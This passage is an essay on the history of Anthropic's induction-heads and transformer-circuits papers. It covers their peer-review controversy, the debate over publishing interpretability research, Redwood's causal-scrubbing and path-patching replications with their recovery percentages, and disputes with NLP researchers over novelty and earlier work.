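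In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP who had praised the Framework paper in 2022, publicly asked mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit their work to BlackboxNLP and the main NLP conferences for review. "We are interested!" he wrote. He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that the main conferences all had interpretability tracks. He thought that shared conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

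Little of this applies directly to the two Anthropic papers. They were visible to NLP researchers, since Belinkov discussed the first one in Quanta Magazine within four months of its publication. The Framework paper also has a long section on related work. In 2023 Belinkov complained that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of research, but that paper was by different authors.

The objection about quality control is stronger. No independent referee checked the extrapolation from small models to large ones before the hypothesis became widely known. The papers also set an example that was harder for less well-connected researchers to follow. Anthropic could call on fourteen expert readers, while a newcomer posting on a forum might have none. Distill's editors had listed feedback for junior researchers among the benefits of journals, though they doubted that journals were good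 at providing it.

### Why researchers stayed away

Speed and format partly explain the reluctance to seek peer review. Conference review takes months, and a printed paper cannot include an interactive attention diagram. Distill's editors noted that even arXiv supported only PDFs.

The ACL's preprint policy was another obstacle. It restricted authors from posting a paper under their own names shortly before a submission deadline and during review, which was awkward for people used to posting results as soon as they were ready. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the policy discouraged submissions and note that the ACL had removed the problem by 2024. The policy cannot have been the whole explanation, because the large general machine learning conferences allowed preprints throughout.

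Some safety researchers worried instead that the field published too much. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, published on 21 April, feared that the field's findings might advance capabilities faster than safety. They proposed that researchers first show work with high potential for misuse to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

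Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that interpretability had so far contributed very little to AI capabilities. They did not find this very reassuring, because they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. Past work might have been harmless only because the tools were still weak.

The people they consulted disagreed sharply. Nate Soares favoured a large research community that shared its results internally and kept them from the rest of the world. A post from the same year, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, praised interpretability research but likewise argued that there were reasons to keep even this work closed. Neel Nanda opposed secrecy because the field was still bad at interpretability and needed many more people. He thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish,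 and that newcomers worried about the issue far too much.

The argument against secrecy is much stronger if progress in interpretability depends on good tools than if it depends on a single great insight. A small closed group might find such an insight, but software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The history of the two Anthropic papers better fits the view that progress depends on tools, since outsiders have done much of the work of explaining and testing both papers.

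In the comments, James Payor applied the worry to the transformer circuits work. He thought it was great and was glad to have read it, but still expected that it had been "pretty harmful to publish". Another commenter replied that such work could draw many researchers into interpretability, which would be a huge benefit.

The concrete example was H3, a language model design from December 2022 that largely replaces attention with a state space model. *Interpretability externalities case study* reports that the H3 paper credited the induction-heads paper as an inspiration, as did a paper on a successor called Hyena. H3 is attractive because it needs less computation on long texts. For a text of n tokens, computation grows in proportion to n² for attention and n log n for H3, so doubling the length quadruples the computation for attention and slightly more than doubles it for H3.

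Commenters disagreed about how much this mattered. One said that no capability advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a leading model, because building extra structure into networks usually stops helping as the networks grow. Another answered that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in safety. Companies have since released large models that combine state space layers with attention, so the first commenter's claim looks weaker than it did in 2023. It is unclear how much the study of induction heads contributed to those models, and other people might well have developed them without it.

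Anthropic published both papers on an open website without peer review, which drew opposite complaints. Some NLP researchers wanted work of this kind to go through conferences where more academics would see it, while Payor would have preferred fewer people to see it.

### BlackboxNLP 2023 and the move to conferences

The two communities met at BlackboxNLP in Singapore on 7 December 2023. The *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) list "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations" among the workshop's topics. The organisers accepted 29 full papers and 17 extended abstracts from 66 submissions. Nanda presented one of the full papers as a talk. He had written it with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg, and Wattenberg had commented on both Anthropic papers before their release.

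The organisers, including Belinkov, had invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to an hour-long panel at the end of the day to discuss the divide between the communities. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that his community had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialist NLP venues that shared its aims and methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both served on the workshop's programme committee, so their account comes from the NLP side.

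Researchers who described their work as mechanistic interpretability had already begun to move to general conferences, with papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. In July 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its organisers included Nanda, the NLP researcher Mor Geva and Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the post on whether to publish at all.

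Belinkov got only part of what he had asked for. In slides from November 2024, Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic interpretability researchers still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite the outreach. More of their work now went through peer review, but usually not at the venues where referees were most likely to know the older NLP literature.

Collaboration between institutions became easier to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organisations and universities including Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. One of them was Jeff Wu, who had been one of the five outside readers of the Framework paper in 2021 and was now at Anthropic.

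The two original papers do not appear to have gone through formal peer review since publication. In December 2026, the citation notice on each still listed only the Transformer Circuits Thread as the place of publication, even though the induction-heads paper had been on arXiv for more than four years.

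## Outside researchers repeat the small-model experiments

The first replications of the induction-heads paper were the two comments that Anthropic published with it. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the circuit in small transformers, and Tom Lieberum looked for the behaviour in larger public models. In late 2022 Redwood tested the standard account of the circuit much more strictly and found that, in one small model, the account explained only about a third of what the induction heads contributed.

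### The two printed replications

Scherlis reported that induction heads appeared reliably in Redwood's two-layer attention-only models, often as a single induction head paired with a single previous-token head. To test how closely these heads fitted their descriptions, Scherlis replaced each head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from removing the head. For example, if removing a head raises the loss by 1 unit and idealising its scores raises it by 0.35, the idealised version recovers 65 percent of the head's effect on the loss.

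Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the previous-token head's effect, so the textbook description of where that head attends is nearly perfect. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row, so that "A B C … A B" leads to C, recovered another 10 percent, which left about a quarter of the head's effect missing.

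The weights matched the Framework paper's circuit. K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head moved a token's identity into a new subspace, and the induction head's weights mapped it back. The OV circuit also linked tokens with similar meanings, so the copying was not wholly literal. Olsson and colleagues printed the comment as one paragraph without data, so readers had to take the percentages on trust.

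Lieberum applied the paper's behavioural criterion to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. He found candidate heads mostly from the middle layers onwards, such as head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. He tested them on a passage from Harry Potter whose first paragraph appeared twice. Almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

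Lieberum rightly called the heads he found "potential" induction heads, because repeated prose is weaker evidence than the random tokens of the original test. But he tested models with billions of parameters that Anthropic had not trained, and he put an interactive version online. His result supports the claim that the behaviour is common, though it does not show what circuit produces the behaviour or how much in-context learning the behaviour explains.

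He criticized only the paper's interest in the shortest context in which induction heads can form. He had already seen models learn induction easily on artificial data with a context of four tokens, just enough for "A B A B", so he thought the minimum depended on how useful induction is for the training data.

### Swapping activations instead of deleting them

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in late 2022, began from the complaint that the field had no standard way to measure the quality of an explanation of part of a network, so each team invented its own checks. One of its examples was the six arguments in the induction-heads paper.

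Olsson and colleagues had tested heads by setting their outputs to zero while holding the attention patterns of all later heads fixed. This shows whether a head's output matters, but not where the head gets its information. Deleting a previous-token head this way leaves the induction heads' attention patterns unchanged, even though in the textbook circuit they need that head to find their targets.

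Redwood also objected to setting a component's output to zero. Suppose a component outputs 4 or 6 at random, whatever the text, and a later layer only works if it receives a value near 5. The component carries no information about the text, yet setting its output to zero breaks the model. Replacing the output with its average, 5, avoids this failure but supplies a value the component never produces, and removes variation that the rest of the model normally has to handle.

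Redwood's alternative was resampling ablation. The researcher runs the model on a second text, chosen at random, and inserts the component's output from that run into the run on the first text. The inserted value is typical of the component but unrelated to the right answer for the first text. If the loss barely changes, the component was not carrying information the model needed there.

Causal scrubbing tests an entire explanation at once by swapping activations inside the model. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of steps, matches each step to a part of the model and states which inputs it depends on. The algorithm then makes every swap that should be harmless if the diagram is right.

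For example, a model might receive three numbers, and a researcher might think that its component A checks whether the first is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so A's output on one should work equally well on the other. The second and third numbers should not affect A's output, so the algorithm can replace them with anything. If the loss rises after all these swaps, the diagram is missing something. Geiger (2025) later brought causal scrubbing and several related methods under a general theory called causal abstraction.

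Redwood used a simple form of the test for induction heads. The team mostly made claims about which routes through the network carried useful information, and made few about what each part computed. They paired each text with one random other text and fed the other text through every route the explanation left out.

### The textbook account recovers 35 percent

The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. It received information about word order only in its queries and keys, not in the residual stream. The team looked at attention patterns and identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first.

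The researchers did not measure the loss everywhere. In an earlier draft of the work, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that induction heads seem to do several related things. They respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, and they sometimes match tokens that are only similar. Which of these behaviours researchers have to explain depends on the data they choose.

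Redwood chose text positions where plain induction tends to help. For a pair of neighbouring tokens A and B, the team compared two simple predictors. The first used only P₀, the general frequency with which B follows A. The second adjusted this for what had happened earlier in the same text:

P(B | A) = σ(log P₀(B | A) − log P₀(not B | A) + βm − βn)

Here m is the number of times B followed an earlier occurrence of A, n is the number of times something else did, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ turns the result into a probability. The team listed each token A after which the second predictor did better on average by at least a small margin. It then measured the loss only on predictions made directly after listed tokens. Induction gives the wrong answer in many of these cases. Redwood kept them because it also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use induction.

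On these predictions, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the team fed the two induction heads an unrelated text and left everything else alone, the loss rose to 0.213. That is an increase of a third, so the heads clearly mattered. The difference of 0.053 became the yardstick for every explanation. If the model has loss L after scrubbing, the explanation recovers

(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

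of the difference. A loss of 0.1945, for instance, gives 0.0185 / 0.053, or 35 percent. An explanation scores zero if it does no better than feeding the heads unrelated text, and 100 percent if the scrubbed model does as well as the intact one.

The textbook account makes a claim about each of an induction head's three inputs, and Redwood tested these separately:

- The values come only from the token at the attended position, straight from its embedding. This recovered 90 percent.
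- The keys come only from the previous-token head, and only from what it copied from one position back. This recovered 79 percent.
- The queries come only from the embedding of the current token. This recovered 51 percent.

With all three restrictions applied, the model recovered 35 percent. The result was worst for the query, although this part of the textbook circuit seems to need the least explanation, since the head only has to identify the current token.

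### Four refinements

The team then added routes back, one kind at a time, to find out what the simple account had missed.

First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads can learn to read this copy as well as the original. First-layer heads other than the previous-token head also sometimes attend to the previous position. The first refinement let the induction heads use all these copies, but took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated text. The induction heads could therefore rely on where a first-layer head usually attends, but not on how it responded to this particular text. The total rose from 35 to 62 percent.

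The second refinement allowed queries and keys to draw on the last three tokens instead of one. An induction head can then respond more strongly when several tokens match, as with the "D" and "urs" before "ley" in "Dursley". This brought the total to 76 percent. Of the windows the team tried, three tokens was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

Next, the team noticed that two or three first-layer heads tend to attend to every earlier copy of the current token. On the word "Democratic", for example, one head attended to every earlier "Democratic". Averaging a head's attention over many texts hides this pattern because the copies appear in different places in each text. The third refinement therefore gave these heads and the previous-token head their real inputs without restriction, and recovered 91 percent.

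The team was pleased with the score but not with the explanation, which didn't specify what these heads do. An explanation that treats every route as important would recover 100 percent without being informative.

The fourth refinement replaced this blanket permission with a specific claim, that the repeated-token heads act as if they attended only to the current token. In the first layer, every copy of "Democratic" has the same embedding, so a head produces the same output whether it attends to earlier copies or only to the current one. Redwood kept the output each such head would have produced by attending only to the current token, and scrubbed the remainder. The queries still recovered 97 percent, almost as much as before. The total fell to 86 percent because the previous-token head was restricted again, but the team preferred this version because it specified what the repeated-token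 heads contribute.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Copies made by other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Repeated-token and previous-token heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Repeated-token heads treated as reading the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

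Redwood's short summary gives the final result as 86 percent, but the introduction to the detailed account gives 89. The higher figure comes from a fifth refinement, described in an appendix, which handles cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the head attends from "ve" to "I" instead of to the apostrophe. The team sorted positions into typical and atypical and allowed swaps only within each group. They knew this was too crude, because the head fails in different ways after different tokens.

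Most of the rise from 35 to 86 percent came from the first refinement, which added 27 points, and the fourth, which added 10. Both mainly concern how information about the tokens being compared reaches the induction heads. Only the second, which added 14 points, changes the rule itself, from matching one token to matching several. The rise therefore does not mean that the heads were mostly doing something other than induction. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team made the changes, but the gains suggest that the textbook account describes the heads' procedure more accurately than it describes how information reaches them.

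Redwood described the first experiment to several of the induction-heads paper's authors and asked them to guess how much the simple account would recover. Their guesses were roughly right. Earlier work had also mentioned looser matching on several tokens, as Redwood acknowledged, and Scherlis had measured it. The extra composition in the Framework paper's corrected diagram is also consistent with the result. The result counts more against readers who took the minimal circuit for the whole mechanism than against the authors.

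### The same test on all tokens

Redwood had noted that the scores fell when it measured the loss on all tokens. In April 2023, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues published an all-token version of the experiment in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, apparently using the same two-layer model. They used path patching, a simpler relative of causal scrubbing that only tests which routes through a network matter, and ran it on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts.

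Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also measured error differently. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, so an explanation's errors could cancel if it raised the loss on one token and lowered it on another. For example, if the loss rises from 1.0 to 1.5 on one token and falls from 1.5 to 1.0 on the next, the average does not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, which gives 0.5 in this example.

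By this stricter standard, the textbook account explained 28.2 percent. Allowing for the copies that first-layer heads make raised this to 48.6 percent, and matching on up to three tokens raised it to 55.2 percent.

To find the rest, the team looked at individual tokens where their explanation did badly. One text, about the musician Jon Batiste, mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicted "Folk", as an induction head would. The scrubbed model was worse at induction and so did better on "Jazz". But it did worse on repeated names such as "Newport", even where no matching phrase came before them.

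Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that one of the two induction heads also follows a cruder rule, which they called parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens of kinds that tend to recur, such as names, and makes them more likely whatever the current token is. The explanation's average error was 0.777 on tokens where copying from earlier in the text would help, compared with 0.219 on tokens where induction in particular would help. Adding parroting to the explanation raised the total to 73.5 percent.

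Parroting departs further from the textbook account than anything in the 2022 study. The other changes mostly concern how an induction head finds its match, but in parroting, a head that appears to be an induction head copies without finding a match. However, more than a quarter of the two heads' effect remained unexplained, and the team thought the heads might have other functions.

### What the percentages can bear

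Averages can hide large errors as well as small ones. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, published on 27 March 2023, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues tested causal scrubbing on artificial programs whose workings they already knew. One program added four numbers, and the method largely succeeded in giving worse scores to worse explanations when tested on 24 explanations of the order of addition. But they built other cases in which a false explanation scored 100 percent.

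The simplest case involves two binary digits. The right answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The program always returns the first digit, so it is wrong half the time. Suppose a researcher believes that it returns the second digit. Causal scrubbing then keeps the second digit and replaces the first at random, so the program's output is random and still wrong half the time. Because the average error has not changed, the false explanation appears to be perfect.

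Scheurer and colleagues warned that cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly to begin with, and recommended looking at the loss on individual examples. Path patching does this, and the textbook account scored low there too, so cancellation cannot explain why that account looked incomplete. But cancellation may have inflated the refined account's 86 percent.

The percentage also depends on which baseline counts as zero. Redwood tried causal scrubbing on another small transformer, which judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Redwood's most detailed explanation of the model recovered 72 percent of the loss. But the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26 percent chance of balance, the true rate in the data, would have had a loss of 0.573. The score looked good because the baseline was a confident model with its answers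 shuffled, which does extremely badly. The induction study used a more sensible baseline, but Chan and colleagues caution that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction" in any case. It can fall below zero or exceed 100.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote a few months after publication that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret such numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95 percent. With lower scores, he could not tell whether an explanation was missing details or was too incomplete to be useful.

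Shlegeris was harsher in a later review, writing that the results had shown that induction heads "are not the simple circuit which many people claimed". He said such negative findings led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thought few people had taken up the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he believed they deserved.

Neel Nanda had welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that its standard for what counts as a circuit was too strict. He argued about this at length with Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, both of Redwood, in December 2023, and the three published the conversation as *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris, 2023). One of the two Redwood researchers asserted that there are no induction heads, in the sense of heads whose behavior is well explained by induction. The participants roughly guessed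 that code for strict induction would recover 10 to 20 percent of a so-called induction head's effect. That is lower than Redwood's published figures for the textbook account, 35 and 28 percent, and nobody in the conversation offered a new experiment to support it.

Nanda replied that the Framework paper had found induction in the heads' weights but had not shown that the heads did nothing else. He had never supposed that the mechanism was perfectly clean. He thought it important that induction heads had shown a model's insides to be comprehensible, since they might not have been. He also suspected that some of the unexplained loss came from the tests, because any swap puts the model into a state it would not normally be in. His opponents saw no reason to blame the tests when the explanation might be wrong.

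The refinements of 2022 support the opponents on this last point. Most of the shortfall disappeared when Redwood added particular routes that it could describe, which would not have happened if the swaps were merely disrupting the model. The test is not impossibly strict either. Another researcher reported in a comment under Shlegeris's review that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. But Nanda is right that a head can score low on strict induction and still mainly perform a looser kind of induction.

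All these percentages come from Redwood, and the detailed ones apparently come from a single model with sixteen heads. They show that the textbook account was incomplete for that model, but not how incomplete it is for others. The few results from other researchers also suggest that the account is incomplete, though they measure different things.

A LessWrong post, *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*, considered how induction heads could work given their limited capacity. The circuit is supposed to work for any tokens A and B, but a head has only a small vector to record which of tens of thousands of tokens came before. The author proposed two detailed mechanisms, both of which required surprisingly efficient compression. In quick tests on a two-layer transformer, induction did not work as completely as it would under the ideal mechanism, and neither proposal explained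 the results well.

Saanum (2025) examined a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, and asked what its induction heads do when the current token has appeared several times with different successors. The textbook rule doesn't specify which successor to predict in this case. Some heads favored the most recent successor and others the first. For some heads, the choice also depended on the tokens before the current one, much as Scherlis and Redwood had found in two-layer models.

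## The dispute over what was new

Elhage and colleagues disclaimed most mathematical novelty before anybody challenged them. They wrote that they did not mean to present their conceptual points as new, and that other papers already contained many of them, explicitly or implicitly. They named the closest precedent, a March 2021 paper by researchers at Google and the Swiss university EPFL that decomposed transformers into paths and came out nine months before their own. Where they knew of no precedent, they assumed that some people who had thought hard about transformers had noticed the same thing.

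Elhage and colleagues also acknowledged the logit lens, a method from the LessWrong user nostalgebraist. It applies W_U, the matrix that produces the logits, to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Their own analysis likewise relied on the fact that layers only add to the stream, but they decided that the stream was the wrong thing to study. Since the stream is a sum, they multiplied out the weights and looked at what each head contributed.

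The papers claimed a different goal from earlier work, which was to explain the mechanism from end to end. Olsson and colleagues also claimed that, as far as they knew, their work on induction heads gave the first mechanistic explanation of a phase change in machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had studied how language models change during training since at least 2019, but they do not dispute this narrower claim.

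### Path expansion and its precedent

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas had another purpose in their March 2021 paper, *Attention is not all you need*. They studied what attention does alone, without MLP layers or skip connections (which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it). They proved that the vectors at different positions then converge extremely fast as layers are added. Each layer roughly cubes the difference between positions. If the constants in the formula equal one, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two.

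For the proof, they wrote the output of a network with L attention layers as a sum over paths:

Σ (P_{h_L} ⋯ P_{h_1}) X (W_{h_1} ⋯ W_{h_L})

X is the input, with one row for each token. A path passes through one head in each layer or skips that layer. P_h contains the attention weights of head h and mixes the rows. W_h is the product of the head's value and output weights and acts on each row separately. A two-layer network with twelve heads in each layer has 169 paths, of which one skips both layers, 24 use one head and 144 use two.

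The corresponding expression in the Framework paper, for the logits of a two-layer model, is

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E + Σ A^{h₂}A^{h₁} ⊗ W_U W_OV^{h₂} W_OV^{h₁} W_E

These are the same three groups of paths, and the precedent extends beyond them. Dong and colleagues also paired the weight matrices in the same way, with a combined query-key matrix and a combined value-output matrix, and remarked that one kind of operation works across tokens and the other on each token alone.

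Elhage and colleagues extended every path to run from the input vocabulary to the output vocabulary, using the matrices W_E and W_U in the expression above. Each term then became a table relating input words to output words, which a person could read. Dong and colleagues did not need such tables because they only wanted to bound the size of a quantity.

The other addition matters more for induction heads. In Dong and colleagues' formula, the attention weights P simply take whatever values the input produces. Elhage and colleagues expanded the attention scores into paths as well. For a head in the second layer, the score that position i gives to position j includes a term of the form

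t_iᵀ W t_{j−1}

where t_i stands for the token at position i and t_{j−1} for the token just before position j. A previous-token head in the first layer supplies the shift from j to j−1. If W is large when its two tokens are the same, the head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, as an induction head does.

Somebody could list all 169 paths in the original decomposition and never notice that the induction head depends on another head. When an induction head copies "ley", the token travels from its embedding through a single head to the output, so Dong and colleagues would count it as a path of length one. The first layer's contribution is included in the values of the attention matrix P and doesn't appear as a separate step in the path.

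The two groups also ran similar experiments. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set, and scored them using only paths of a given length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks. Elhage and colleagues held the attention patterns of their two-layer model fixed and found that paths through two heads contributed little. But they stressed that this ruled out only V-composition as important. The experiment did not test the effect of heads that change where other heads attend, so depth could still matter a great deal even though the longer paths contributed little.

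### From single heads to pairs

By 2019, NLP researchers had catalogued what many individual heads attend to. For *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through a version of BERT with 144 heads. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five did the same with the next token, which is possible because BERT's attention covers the text on both sides. Other heads tracked grammatical relations. One attended from direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.0 percent for the best rule based on distance alone. No single head did well on grammar as a whole.

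Two other papers from 2019 reached compatible results. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted attention patterns into five classes, including attention to neighbouring tokens. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues studied translation models and called a head positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time.

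Previous-token heads were therefore not a new discovery. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that researchers seemed to widely accept that such heads form in many language models.

Elhage and colleagues described the earlier analyses as mostly empirical descriptions of attention patterns, which is a little unfair to some of them. Voita and colleagues also tested which heads mattered. They attached a gate to each head and trained the model to close as many gates as it could. This removed 38 of 48 heads from an English-to-Russian encoder and lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads with clear positional or grammatical functions were removed last. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling some of BERT's heads could improve its results by up to 3.2 percentage points.

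Clark and colleagues also anticipated a detail of how induction heads behave. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to a separator token that carries no meaning. Heads with a recognisable function tended to attend to this token when that function did not apply, and gradient measurements suggested that changing the amount of attention it received would hardly affect the output. The team suspected that attending to the separator was a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. An induction head that finds no match uses the first token of the text in much the same way.

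None of these papers explained how one head uses another's output. Clark and colleagues did devote a section to combinations of heads, in which they trained a classifier that added up the attention weights of all the heads, adjusted for the words involved. It found the right grammatical parent for 77 percent of words. This result showed that the heads jointly held a lot of information about grammar, but because the classifier combined that information outside BERT, it left open whether BERT itself ever did.

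Elhage and colleagues showed such a combination inside their two-layer model. A previous-token head seems unremarkable when listed by itself, because it always attends one place back. It matters in that model because a second head reads its output, and they warned that anyone who missed the connection "would totally misunderstand the role of the previous token head". They also worked out what a head does with the token it attends to, which an attention pattern cannot show. Olsson and colleagues could then claim that models share a circuit as well as a pattern of attention.

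Elhage and colleagues made a real advance on the earlier catalogues of attention heads by using a model's weights to work out how a pair of heads operated together, but the model was tiny. Clark, Voita, Kovaleva and their colleagues had compiled the catalogues from models that people used.

Elhage and colleagues also connected their findings to an existing debate among NLP researchers over whether attention weights explain a model's output. They answered that one can take a head's attention pattern at face value when the head acts alone. Each of the three kinds of composition can make that reading misleading. For example, an induction head's attention pattern is very informative, but it doesn't show why the token before the attended one matters.

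### Matching and copying before transformers

The rule that an induction head follows is older than the transformer. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks, which read a text one character at a time and carry a running state forward. The training strings looked like "c9k8j3f1??c". Each letter is a key, the digit after it is its value, and the question marks show that a query follows. The right answer is 9, because 9 followed the first "c", and an ideal induction head would give the same answer for the same reason.

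An ordinary recurrent network has to squeeze all the pairs into its state. Ba and colleagues gave theirs a second, temporary set of weights, which they updated after every character:

A(t) = λA(t−1) + η h(t)h(t)ᵀ

The vector h(t) is the network's state at time t, η sets how strongly the network stores it, and λ, which they set at 0.95, makes older memories fade. When the network multiplies A by its present state h, the result is

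η Σ λ^{t−τ} h(τ) [h(τ)ᵀ h]

Each past state contributes in proportion to how well it matches the present one, and older states count for less. Ba and colleagues themselves called this a kind of attention to the recent past. The dot product h(τ)ᵀ h has the same role as the match between query and key in a transformer.

The memory helped most when the network was small. With 20 units in the recurrent layer, it cut the error rate to 1.81 percent, compared with 60.81 percent for an LSTM, the standard recurrent design of the time. The LSTM's error rate fell to 1.85 percent with 50 units and to zero with 100. A recurrent network's state after reading "9" still contains some trace of the "c" before it, so it doesn't need a counterpart to the transformer's previous-token head.

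Other researchers used the task to test memory. *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory* (2018) used it along with a harder variant, on which two rival designs failed completely when the sequences were long.

Both the task and a way of solving it by comparing the present with the past existed five years before the Framework paper. The Anthropic papers added that a transformer learns the procedure without being trained specifically for it. Ba and colleagues chose a problem that they said was very well suited to their model's memory, and generated 100,000 training strings for it. The Anthropic models learned to predict ordinary text, in which nothing marks a token as a key or a value and any token may be both. Elhage and colleagues then showed which weights carried out the procedure.

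Olsson and colleagues reviewed research on in-context learning, scaling laws, phase changes and attention in translation, but left out this older work on recall. The omission is fair to criticize, though it is not part of the best-known complaints about novelty.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. The network sees a list of labeled items and then has to give the label of one of them. This task is now used as a simple setting for studying induction heads, and apart from the kind of symbols involved, it is very nearly the one that Ba and colleagues had earlier given their recurrent networks.

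### The case that NLP researchers made

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), the fullest statement of the NLP side, Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the dispute to a move between fields. When Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning researchers mostly worked on images, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affected a network's answer. Many people had begun to doubt them, and Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps.

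Circuits research was a new direction in computer vision. NLP researchers, who had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps from that field, were already examining attention heads and individual neurons. They also trained probes, small classifiers that test what information a model's vectors contain. When the circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, their goals and methods were, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "a direct continuation of the existing field". Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newcomers differed from NLP researchers more in culture than in method.

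They still view the discovery of induction heads favourably, because it moved from single heads to pairs and excited NLP researchers. They object to how the community that grew up afterwards treated earlier work. One of their examples is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another to see what changes. Neel Nanda's guide to the field credited the technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

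The charge of not engaging with earlier work fits the Framework paper poorly. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they followed the lead of several earlier papers on attention heads, discussed how their results related to those papers, and referred readers to a review of research on BERT because they could not do justice to it all. The charge applies better to people who entered the field later. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a student could start with the Framework paper and never read the work it cites.

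Saphra and Wiegreffe also raise an objection that concerns completeness more than credit. Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that cover the whole causal path from a model's input to its output. By that standard, induction heads are only one component. Given "ABABA", a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pair of tokens, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B" again.

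Elhage and colleagues had set their work apart by almost exactly this goal, so it is reasonable to hold them to this standard. They had answers to both questions for their two-layer model. The match between query and key finds the repetition without a separate recognition step, and the OV circuit leads straight to the logits because no later layer stands in between. Redwood's later tests showed that these answers leave out a good deal, even in a model that small. The objection is correct for large models. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers further process the output of the translation head they had found, but they did not trace those layers.

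### Five complaints from 2023

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected social media posts in which NLP researchers vented their frustration. People sometimes treat these posts as reactions to the Anthropic papers. The following five are all from 2023, at least nine months after the second paper appeared.

| Researcher | Complaint | Apparent target |
|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov | The work fails to engage with about five years of research on the same topics | A paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their representations |
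| Jacob Andreas | It is "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again" | Unnamed work on probing |
| Yoav Artzi | The ability is probably not new, and recalls an example in a 2014 paper | Unnamed work on word meaning |
| Shauli Ravfogel | Many of the claims had already appeared, and the post ignores much of the earlier work | An unnamed post that used autoencoders |
| Michael Saxon | Many people who study large language models do not engage with the ACL literature | A group of researchers, and the rules on preprints |

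Belinkov is the only critic whose target is certain, because he tagged Zou and Hendrycks. He called their work important before criticising it, and in 2022 he had called the Framework paper novel.

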